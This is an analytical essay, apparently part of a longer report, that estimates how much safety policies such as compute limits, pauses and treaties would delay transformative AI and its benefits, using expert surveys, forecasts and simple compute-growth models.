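# How Much AI Safety Policy Would Delay the Benefits of Transformative AI

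## What would be delayed, and from what date

The term "transformative AI" goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which defines it as artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who expect such AI hope it will bring cures, longer lives and greater wealth, but many of them also fear that its developers could lose control of it. Safety policies (laws, treaties and company commitments meant to lower that danger) would in some cases slow the technology down and delay any benefits it might bring.

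The losses from delay could be large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks that superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. Some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years and others around the middle of the century. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at roughly 40 years, so if safety policy caused transformative AI to arrive in 2100 instead of 2050, the average person would no longer live to see it.

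Most of the delays under discussion are much shorter than that. A co-author of one 2026 plan told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) conceded that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but added that regulation and public distaste often slow things by far more. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for an indefinite global ban.

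### Capability and benefit

The baseline date is the year an AI capability would arrive without a given policy. The capability delay is the number of years the policy pushes the capability past that date. The benefit delay is the number of years the policy postpones a benefit the capability makes possible, such as a cure.

These delays can differ because a capability exists before its effects appear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people put it into widely used products; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. They note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until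 2045 may both be correct.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the change it causes in society rather than by what a system can do, which complicates the choice of a baseline date. The sensible baseline for the capability is the year a system able to cause such a change first exists, which could be well before anyone sees the change. Writers also use the term loosely. According to *Defining unpacking transformative AI*, some apply it to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which is a lower bar, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Karnofsky developed the idea, published a separate note to stress how large a change it had in mind. These differences in definition can affect the date more than any policy. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were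 69 years apart.

A baseline date taken straight from a forecast may also already include some delay from regulation. Sarma and colleagues list regulatory intervention among the possible causes of a new "AI winter", a long spell of slow progress. If a forecaster who names 2050 has allowed for this, adding the full delay from a safety policy to that date would count part of the delay twice.

### Slowing development, release or use

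Limits on training or research slow development, so the capability itself comes later. For Grace, slowing development includes making slower progress overall, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until researchers can be confident they are safe. Shifting effort may sacrifice fewer benefits than the other two. Grace thinks that narrow systems built with existing techniques could help a good deal with medicine and longevity, though she acknowledges that others disagree.

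Rules on release do not change the capability date, because the company finishes the model and then holds it back while testers examine it. Bostrom's analysis depends on separating the time until human-level AI is technically ready to deploy from any deliberate pause between that point and its release at scale. He thinks policymakers may find the time until readiness hard to change, because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely fix it, whereas company leaders or governments might be able to choose the length of a pause. The benefit delay is then about as long as the pause, or shorter if people use the wait to prepare.

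Rules on use apply even later. A hospital may have access to a model while a medicines regulator still requires trials of a drug the model designed. Many such rules already exist for reasons unrelated to AI, so a new rule's benefit delay includes only the extra waiting it causes.

Suppose a capability would arrive in 2050 and lead to a cure in 2060, after ten years of laboratory work and trials. A policy that delays development by five years moves the cure to 2065 if nothing else changes. Delaying release by another year moves the cure to 2066, so the capability is delayed by five years and the benefit by six. But if doctors could get the same cure from a narrower system that the policy doesn't affect, the cure still arrives in 2060 and the benefit is not delayed.

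A safety policy need not slow AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the Accord does not slow the race between companies. A policy can also reduce benefits without changing when improvements arrive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), customers lose services when improvements arrive later, and also immediately when a company moves computing power from serving them to safety research.

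### The pace that a fifty-year delay requires

The simplest way to judge a fifty-year delay is to measure progress in years at the normal pace. If transformative AI would arrive at the start of 2050 without the policy, then 23 years of normal progress remain at the start of 2027. To delay arrival until the start of 2100, 73 years away, governments could stop all progress for 50 years and then let it resume at its normal pace. Or they could hold progress to 23/73 of its normal pace, about 32 percent, for the whole 73 years.

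If the baseline date is 2030, only three years of normal progress remain. Delaying that date to 2100 would require stopping progress completely for 70 years, or slowing it to 3/73 of its normal pace (about 4 percent) for 73 years.

If *W* years of normal progress remain and policy slows progress to a fraction *p* of its normal pace, transformative AI arrives in *W*/*p* years, and the capability delay is *W*(1/*p* − 1) years. A delay of *D* years therefore requires slowing progress to *W*/(*W* + *D*) of its normal pace.

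| Baseline date | Years of normal progress left from 2027 | Pace needed to postpone arrival to 2100 | Pace needed for a ten-year delay | Arrival at half the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 4% | 23% | 2033 |
| 2035 | 8 | 11% | 44% | 2043 |
| 2040 | 13 | 18% | 57% | 2053 |
| 2050 | 23 | 32% | 70% | 2073 |

The same policy can seem mild or severe depending on when AI would have arrived without it. Halving the pace of progress delays AI by three years if it would have arrived in 2030, and by 23 years if it would have arrived in 2050. Slowing progress to 32 percent of its pace would delay a 2050 arrival to 2100, but a 2030 arrival only to the middle of 2036, a delay of six and a half years. Delaying a 2030 arrival to 2100 would require slowing progress to 4 percent of its pace, which would push a 2050 arrival to about 2587, far later than anyone proposes.

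The delay also depends on how long the policy lasts. Halving the pace of progress for ten years and then returning to normal delays transformative AI by five years on a 2050 baseline. On a 2030 baseline the delay is three years, because the AI arrives before the policy ends. By contrast, a full stop for ten years causes a ten-year delay on every baseline in the table.

Two people can therefore agree on how a law would affect the pace of research and still disagree by decades about the delay. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 and fears that policy will delay it until the end of the century has to assume something close to a worldwide halt lasting seven decades.

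### Why AI improves, and where policy can act

The road comparison assumes a steady normal pace, but AI progress has not been steady. Knowing where that progress comes from helps show what a policy would have to change.

A large part of AI progress comes from compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Developers train a model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data on specialised chips, and more compute has fairly reliably produced better models. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most advanced models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The returns follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute brings a similar fractional improvement, so compute must keep multiplying for steady gains to continue.

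Researchers also find better algorithms, which let the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If compute doubles and better algorithms double what each unit achieves, effective compute rises fourfold.

Better AI models can also accelerate AI research by writing code and running experiments for the people building the next model. Gan models this acceleration during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering (the programming work of building AI models) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In Gan's model, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, for the same compute. In the full-speed case, the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability gain taking about 15 months and the second half about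 three. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, but they show why a year of delay late in the process could hold back far more capability than a year early on.

Compute is probably the easiest input for policy to restrict. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage over it. They can restrict the production and sale of chips. Ideas are harder to restrict, though Grace lists some ways to try, including changes to funding, what laboratories publish and which projects researchers agree to join. To limit how much AI speeds up AI research, a rule could cap the share of compute that a company uses to improve its models. Enforcing the rule would require company information that outsiders mostly lack.

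A cut at any of these points may slow progress by less than the size of the cut. When Gan halves the share of compute that goes to capability research, the 18-month takeoff period grows to 22.1 months rather than doubling to 36. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so half the research compute still gives about 71 percent of the pace. That alone would stretch the period to about 25 months. Compute also grows in the meantime, so a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips, which brings the period down to 22.1 months.

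The percentages in the table therefore measure the pace of progress, and the restrictions needed to slow progress that much might have to be much tighter. With Gan's square-root returns, slowing progress to 32 percent of its normal pace would mean limiting research compute to about 10 percent of what normal progress would have used at the same stage, and slowing it to 4 percent would mean a limit of about 0.2 percent. Other assumptions about returns would give different figures, and nobody knows which assumptions are right for the coming decades.

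Growth in compute also shortens the delay from a full stop. If laboratories stop training while factories keep making chips, the compute that accumulates during the pause, called a compute overhang, speeds up development once the pause ends. A fifty-year stop delays transformative AI by the full fifty years only if chip production and algorithmic progress also stop.

The delay also depends on who slows down. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by many together. A developer ahead of its rivals can use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If it stops for longer, its own models come later, but a rival's may still arrive on the baseline date. A worldwide capability delay requires a policy that binds every developer that could build transformative AI first.

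### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody can observe transformative AI arriving both with and without a safety policy, so all the evidence on delay is indirect. Surveys and forecasts give baseline dates, but the people who provide them have no track record on this event, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Calculations from computing power use countable inputs such as chips and dollars and can translate a particular limit into years, but Sarma and colleagues caution that modest changes to some inputs move the resulting dates by decades. A policy proposal shows how much delay its proponents want, but it is poor evidence of the delay a government would adopt and enforce. Theoretical models derive a waiting time from stated assumptions about risk, and are only as good as those assumptions. Delays at AI companies are real cases, but one company's hold on one product is weak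 evidence about a limit on the whole industry. Medicine and nuclear power have decades of experience with safety rules, but in those fields the product did not speed up its own development. Studies of how earlier technologies spread are more relevant to benefit delay than to capability delay. Factories took two to four decades to show the full gains from electricity, but software can reach its users far faster.

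## Expert surveys and forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

In the largest recent surveys, AI researchers and experienced forecasters give a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by dates between 2042 and 2050. Some individual forecasters name the early 2030s. These forecasts are based on different questions and different assumptions about regulation, so the dates are harder to compare than they look.

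### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It gathered answers for the latest in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. It then dropped people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042.

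*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Their answers therefore give a baseline date for a capability, which is demanding because "every task" includes physical work.

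In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of arrival to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half for the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average curve crossed 50 percent, rather than a typical respondent's date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve several judgement calls.

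The format of the question made a large difference. Respondents who were asked to name a year for each fixed probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. For those asked to name a probability for each fixed year, the 50% point was 34 years away, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got 2047. The forecast also depends on who responds. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else.

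The date has also changed a lot between editions. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059 and later revised it.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, which may explain much of the 13-year drop. But those surveys also included the same 32 specific tasks, and the expected dates for those moved only one year earlier on average. It is hard to see why a year of news should move the date for "every task" so much more than the dates for a long list of particular tasks, so the general date probably reflects mood as well as evidence.

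Revisions of this size are as large as many of the policy delays under discussion. If the baseline arrival date moves from 2050 to 2042, progress would have to slow to about 21 percent of its normal pace, rather than 32 percent, to postpone arrival to 2100.

The sample could bias the dates in either direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts has the opposite worry, because the companies building the most advanced models publish less and less at the venues the sample was drawn from, so it probably contains too few of their researchers. If those researchers expect faster progress, the dates are too late. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Each edition so far has brought the date forward, so a survey run today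 would more likely give a year before 2042 than after it.

### How far the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked other respondents a similar question about occupations. It defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers to the two questions were decades apart in every edition of the survey, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every job.

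| Edition | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. In recounting this result, Sarma and colleagues paraphrase high-level machine intelligence as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human. That bar is much lower than full automation and would easily explain the gap, but the actual survey question did not use it.

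They do suggest some possible explanations. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led respondents to give a later date for full automation. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it.

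A difference in instructions may also explain part of the gap between the dates given for high-level machine intelligence and full automation, which was 56 years in the latest edition. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when dating high-level machine intelligence, but gave no such instruction for full automation. The gap could therefore include the delay that researchers expect from wars, bans and other disruptions. Disruption is not a very plausible explanation for the whole gap, because in the 2023 edition respondents gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. That is a ten-year difference even at the early end, where there is little time for disruption to build up. Because the two questions differ in several ways, nobody can say how much of the gap comes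 from the instruction.

Neither date is quite right for estimating the effects of delay, because benefits on the scale that Bostrom describes would need superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Counting from the newer date of 2042, such machines would be only slightly more likely than not by 2072. The median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (by a factor of ten, for example) within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance within thirty.

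### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from April 20 to May 11, 2026, well over a year after AI Impacts collected its data.

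The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their date was 2047.

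These experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and they see a 20 percent chance that it does not. If one treats the medians as the views of a single person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent sometime in the late 2050s and 60 percent by 2065.

The 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 covers every possible reason, including technical failure, economic collapse and safety policy. The median expert therefore seems to give a delay past the end of the century, from safety policy alone, a chance well below one in five. A delay that long would not affect the 2050 date, because the institute asked for a date only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

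The panel also forecast AI's effect on society, which is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. On a ten-level scale of technologies, experts on average gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and an 11 percent chance that it would rank one level higher, with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 percent chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with about 20 percent for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but many experts apparently expect very large effects from systems that fall short of the institute's definition of AGI. If they are right, a policy might delay AGI without delaying a good part of the benefits.

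The panel's forecasts may be too slow. The institute asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. One benchmark is weak evidence about a date in 2050, but the error is in the direction the AI Impacts revisions would suggest.

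Experts also disagree widely, which a median hides. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

### Earlier dates and looser definitions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects AGI considerably sooner. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. His main argument is that the length of tasks AI can handle has been growing exponentially. AI that speeds up its own improvement could bring the date forward, though he doesn't think anyone knows by how much. He says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,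 has made some of the best attempts to model this, but even they have low confidence in the answer.

Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. About 22 percent of respondents thought AGI already existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent in three to five years. The sample is small, so these percentages deserve little weight. But if the researchers who think AGI already exists are right, safety policy can delay only better systems and wider use.

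### What each forecast assumes about policy

The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence comes closest to a no-policy baseline, because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the first two editions used the same condition. The 2024 edition very likely kept it, since Grace's post on the survey's methodology, *FAQ*, calls the other editions very similar to the 2023 one.

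It is unclear how respondents interpreted the instruction to assume no major negative disruption. A worldwide ban on AI research would surely count as one, so their forecasts should exclude the delay it would cause, though respondents who favor a ban might not consider it negative. A licensing rule that slowed companies by a few months might not count, so respondents who expected one may have included that delay in their forecasts.

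For 39 narrower milestones, AI Impacts asked more directly about what is technically possible. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. This definition excludes delay from a laboratory's own restraint at the last step, but the forecasts can still reflect earlier restrictions on what the laboratory would know or own by then.

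The Forecasting Research Institute's question, as published, sets no condition on policy, so panelists who expected regulation could account for it, and presumably did. More kinds of policy can affect the AGI date under this definition than under the AI Impacts wording. Because the system must be commercially available, a government that let a company finish a model but not sell it would delay the AGI date without delaying capabilities. A heavy tax on chips could do the same by raising running costs above the definition's limit of five times the cost of human labour.

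Alexander mostly leaves regulation out of his forecast of when AGI arrives. His reasons for expecting later dates are technical, such as a shortage of compute from about 2028 or trouble getting models to learn continuously. He counts regulatory hurdles as one part of what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. The gap also includes release, adoption and training the systems for particular uses. He gives a 25 percent chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten.

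| Forecast | Date for even odds | What has to happen | Treatment of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Assumes no major negative disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | 2098 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | No instruction about disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats top professionals at non-physical work | No stated condition, so expected regulation may count |
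| Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Regulatory hurdles fall in a separate diffusion gap |

### Why subtraction does not give the effect of policy

The two main surveys give dates eight years apart, but policy may not be the reason. The AI Impacts forecast leaves policy out and gives 2042, while the Forecasting Research Institute's includes policy and gives 2050. The surveys also differ in almost everything else. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 about all work, and the institute asked a more varied panel in 2026 about non-physical work. Leaving out physical work and having 16 more months of AI progress should both have made the institute's date earlier, yet it is later. Because wording alone can move a date by 56 years, the eight-year gap could reflect a large policy effect that other differences partly cancel, or no policy effect at all.

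Subtracting one forecast date from another can give the wrong delay even when both dates come from the same forecaster and use the same definition of transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2040 without a treaty and in 2080 with one, and gives the treaty a 20 percent chance. The treaty would cause a 40-year delay. Her overall average date is 2048, but her overall median is still 2040, the same as her no-treaty date. Subtracting the no-treaty date from that median gives a delay of zero, because the median doesn't depend on how long the delay is in an unlikely case.

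Most surveys report medians or similar figures, which barely reflect a small chance of a very long delay. For the same reason, a forecaster can publish and defend a date in the 2040s while taking seriously the possibility of a policy that lasts for decades.

### Explicit allowances for regulation

Matthew Barnett, who has written extensively on AI forecasting, thinks forecasters should state explicitly how they account for regulation. He was discussing Bio Anchors, a model that uses trends in computing power to forecast when transformative AI will arrive and excludes events that might halt normal research. Barnett accepted that forecasters may leave regulation out if they do so openly. But he argued that if regulation delayed progress by a hypothetical 20 years, every such forecast would have omitted one of the most important factors.

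Barnett expected regulation because, to transform the economy, AI would need to take over a good deal of management and make many decisions without human approval. He doubted that politicians, voters and ethics committees would simply let this happen. He acknowledged that cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers all spread with relatively few rules. But governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and engineers often refuse to work on such technologies for fear of a public backlash.

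Barnett also answered two common objections. The first is that slowing AI is too hard. He replied, much as Carlsmith does, that governments can control the supply of chips, and that in 2020 they imposed sweeping restrictions within weeks when the pandemic seemed dangerous enough. The second is that no country would give up the advantage of being first. Barnett found this more plausible, but noted that Bertrand Russell had thought only a world government could keep nations from using nuclear weapons, and that events had not supported this view.

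Other participants were not persuaded. One expected governments to react only once AGI had arrived, since people tend to play down each advance after it happens. This critic added that the pandemic response faded quickly and that governments would want AGI for themselves. Barnett replied that the response faded in nearly every country, so politics was probably not the cause, and that rules on manufacturing have tended to last longer. Participants in a related exchange made a point that seems more important, which is that regulation might greatly delay the broad use of AI in the economy but delay the dangerous capability itself much less. If so, most of Barnett's allowance should be counted as delay to the benefits.

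One forecaster in that exchange gave a better than 10 percent chance to drastic limits on chips, which would cut the effective compute available to the largest developers by more than 99 percent compared with an unregulated path. That probability would hardly move a median date, for the reason given in the treaty example, but it could add years to an average. These arguments are informal, several years old and based on a choice of historical comparisons. They make a good case for including an allowance but don't establish how large it should be.

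### Forecasts that depend on a policy

The better way to estimate the delay from a particular pause, treaty or compute cap would be to ask forecasters for two dates, one with the policy and one without. The headline dates from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute don't come in such pairs. The institute did ask its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers may help show how much panelists worry about regulation, but not how many years of delay they expect from it.

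A survey that asked for two arrival dates, one with a policy and one without, would still need careful wording. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty if AI is advancing fast and looks dangerous. A forecaster told to assume a treaty may therefore infer that AGI was close, and give an earlier date than she would if the treaty were unrelated to AI progress. The difference between her two dates would then understate the delay. To avoid this, the question would have to specify the state of the technology when the policy begins. It would also have to say how long the policy lasts and which countries obey it.

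The 2023 AI Impacts survey includes something close to a conditional question, but about the past. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least.

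This gives some support to people who want policy to work through compute. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. If these answers are right, a good deal of progress would continue under a policy that limited only compute. Individual estimates varied enormously, and so many people answered "0%" or "100%" that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

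## Calculating delay from limits on computing power

One can calculate the delay that a limit on compute would cause instead of asking researchers to guess it. In the simplest model, a capability arrives once effective compute reaches some threshold. The calculation requires only a baseline arrival date and the growth rates of effective compute with and without the limit, so it works even though nobody knows the threshold for transformative AI.

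Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves every year. Both figures are close to common estimates from 2024. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. Using logarithms lets us add the growth rates instead of multiplying them. Let *c* be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor for compute (ln 4.5, or 1.50) and *a* the same for algorithms (ln 3, or 1.10). The logarithm of effective compute then rises by *c* + *a*, or 2.60, each year.

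### One-off cuts and a permanent freeze

A one-off cut takes away a share *f* of compute and leaves the growth rates alone. It lowers the logarithm of effective compute by ln(1/(1 − *f*)). Developers regain that ground at *c* + *a* a year, so the capability delay in years is:

ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / (*c* + *a*)

Removing 1 percent of compute delays transformative AI by about 1.4 days. Removing half delays it by about 3 months, 90 percent by 11 months, and 99 percent by 21 months. The delay is the same for any baseline date, provided the cut comes well before it. A 99 percent cut moves arrival from the start of 2030 to late 2031, or from the start of 2050 to late 2051.

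These delays are short because compute grows so fast. A one-off cut would cause a ten-year delay only if it left developers with about one 200-billionth of their compute. Even a very harsh limit causes only a short delay if compute keeps growing at its old rate from the lower level.

A permanent freeze works differently. Compute stays where it is and only algorithms improve. If *W* years of normal progress remain, the logarithm of effective compute still has to rise by *W*(*c* + *a*), but it now rises by only *a* a year. The wait in years becomes:

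*W*(*c* + *a*) / *a*

At these growth rates, a permanent worldwide freeze on compute multiplies the remaining time until transformative AI by 2.37. If AI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2030, the wait grows from three years to about 7, and arrival moves to early 2034. If it would otherwise arrive at the start of 2050, the wait grows from 23 years to about 54, and arrival moves to about 2081. The freeze slows progress to 42 percent of its normal pace, but delaying arrival from 2050 to 2100 would require slowing it to 32 percent. On these assumptions, governments would also have to slow algorithmic progress to achieve that delay.

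A milder limit on compute growth would cause an intermediate delay. Suppose policy halved *c*, so that compute grew about 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. On the 2030 baseline, the remaining time would rise from 3 years to 4.2, a delay of a little over one year. On the 2050 baseline, it would rise from 23 years to about 32, a delay of about nine years.

### Newer growth rates

More recent estimates of both kinds of growth are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

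Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates it at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This includes gains from better training data, which he thinks may account for most of the progress. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and the statistical methods assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, which cluster around threefold to fourfold a year.

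| Yearly growth in compute and in algorithms | Delay from removing 50% of compute | Delay from removing 90% | Delay from removing 99% | 2030 baseline after a permanent freeze | 2050 baseline after a permanent freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold and 3-fold | 3.2 months | 11 months | 21 months | 2034 | 2081 |
| 5-fold and 10-fold (Epoch AI's central figures) | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months | 2032 | 2066 |
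| 5-fold and 2-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months | end of 2036 | 2103 |
| 5-fold and 50-fold | 1.5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 2031 | 2059 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens every delay in the table. With Epoch AI's central figures, a permanent freeze delays a 2050 arrival by 16 years, about half as much as with the older figures. Varying compute growth between fourfold and sixfold has a much smaller effect, widening the range in the last column to 2058–2109. The delay from a freeze on compute therefore depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, which is the less certain of the two rates.

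### If algorithmic progress needs compute

The freeze formula assumes that algorithms improve at their usual rate even when compute stops growing. This is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Ho notes that many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, the formula underestimates the delay.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find, but not on the number of researchers. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. After an adjustment period, the rate of algorithmic progress in the model is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of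 the time horizon.

If all progress follows compute in this way, a one-off cut sets developers back to when they last had that much compute, and the delay becomes ln(1/(1 − *f*))/*c*. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, removing half causes a delay of about 5.5 months instead of 3, and removing 99 percent causes a delay of 37 months instead of 21. A permanent freeze has a far larger effect, because algorithmic progress dwindles towards zero.

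Whitfill and colleagues also try a version of their model in which progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on compute. Using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent. Their equation is linear, so stopping the growth of compute would slow it by about 90 percent, and three years of progress would take about thirty. That overstates the wait on a 2030 baseline, since algorithmic progress would take years to slow down that far. The estimate still shows how much the delay depends on whether compute or ideas are scarce.

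The evidence for their model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. Across 30 data points, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their model predicts. But this tests how capability depends on training compute, and provides little evidence about whether developing better algorithms requires compute for experiments.

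Ho describes another way compute can drive algorithmic progress. Some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. If most measured progress comes from a few methods like this, a freeze would stop developers from getting the larger savings. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Ho points out that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

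### A simulated freeze

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI progress depends partly on compute. The model forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and then when there will be superintelligence. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model also uses an effective compute threshold.

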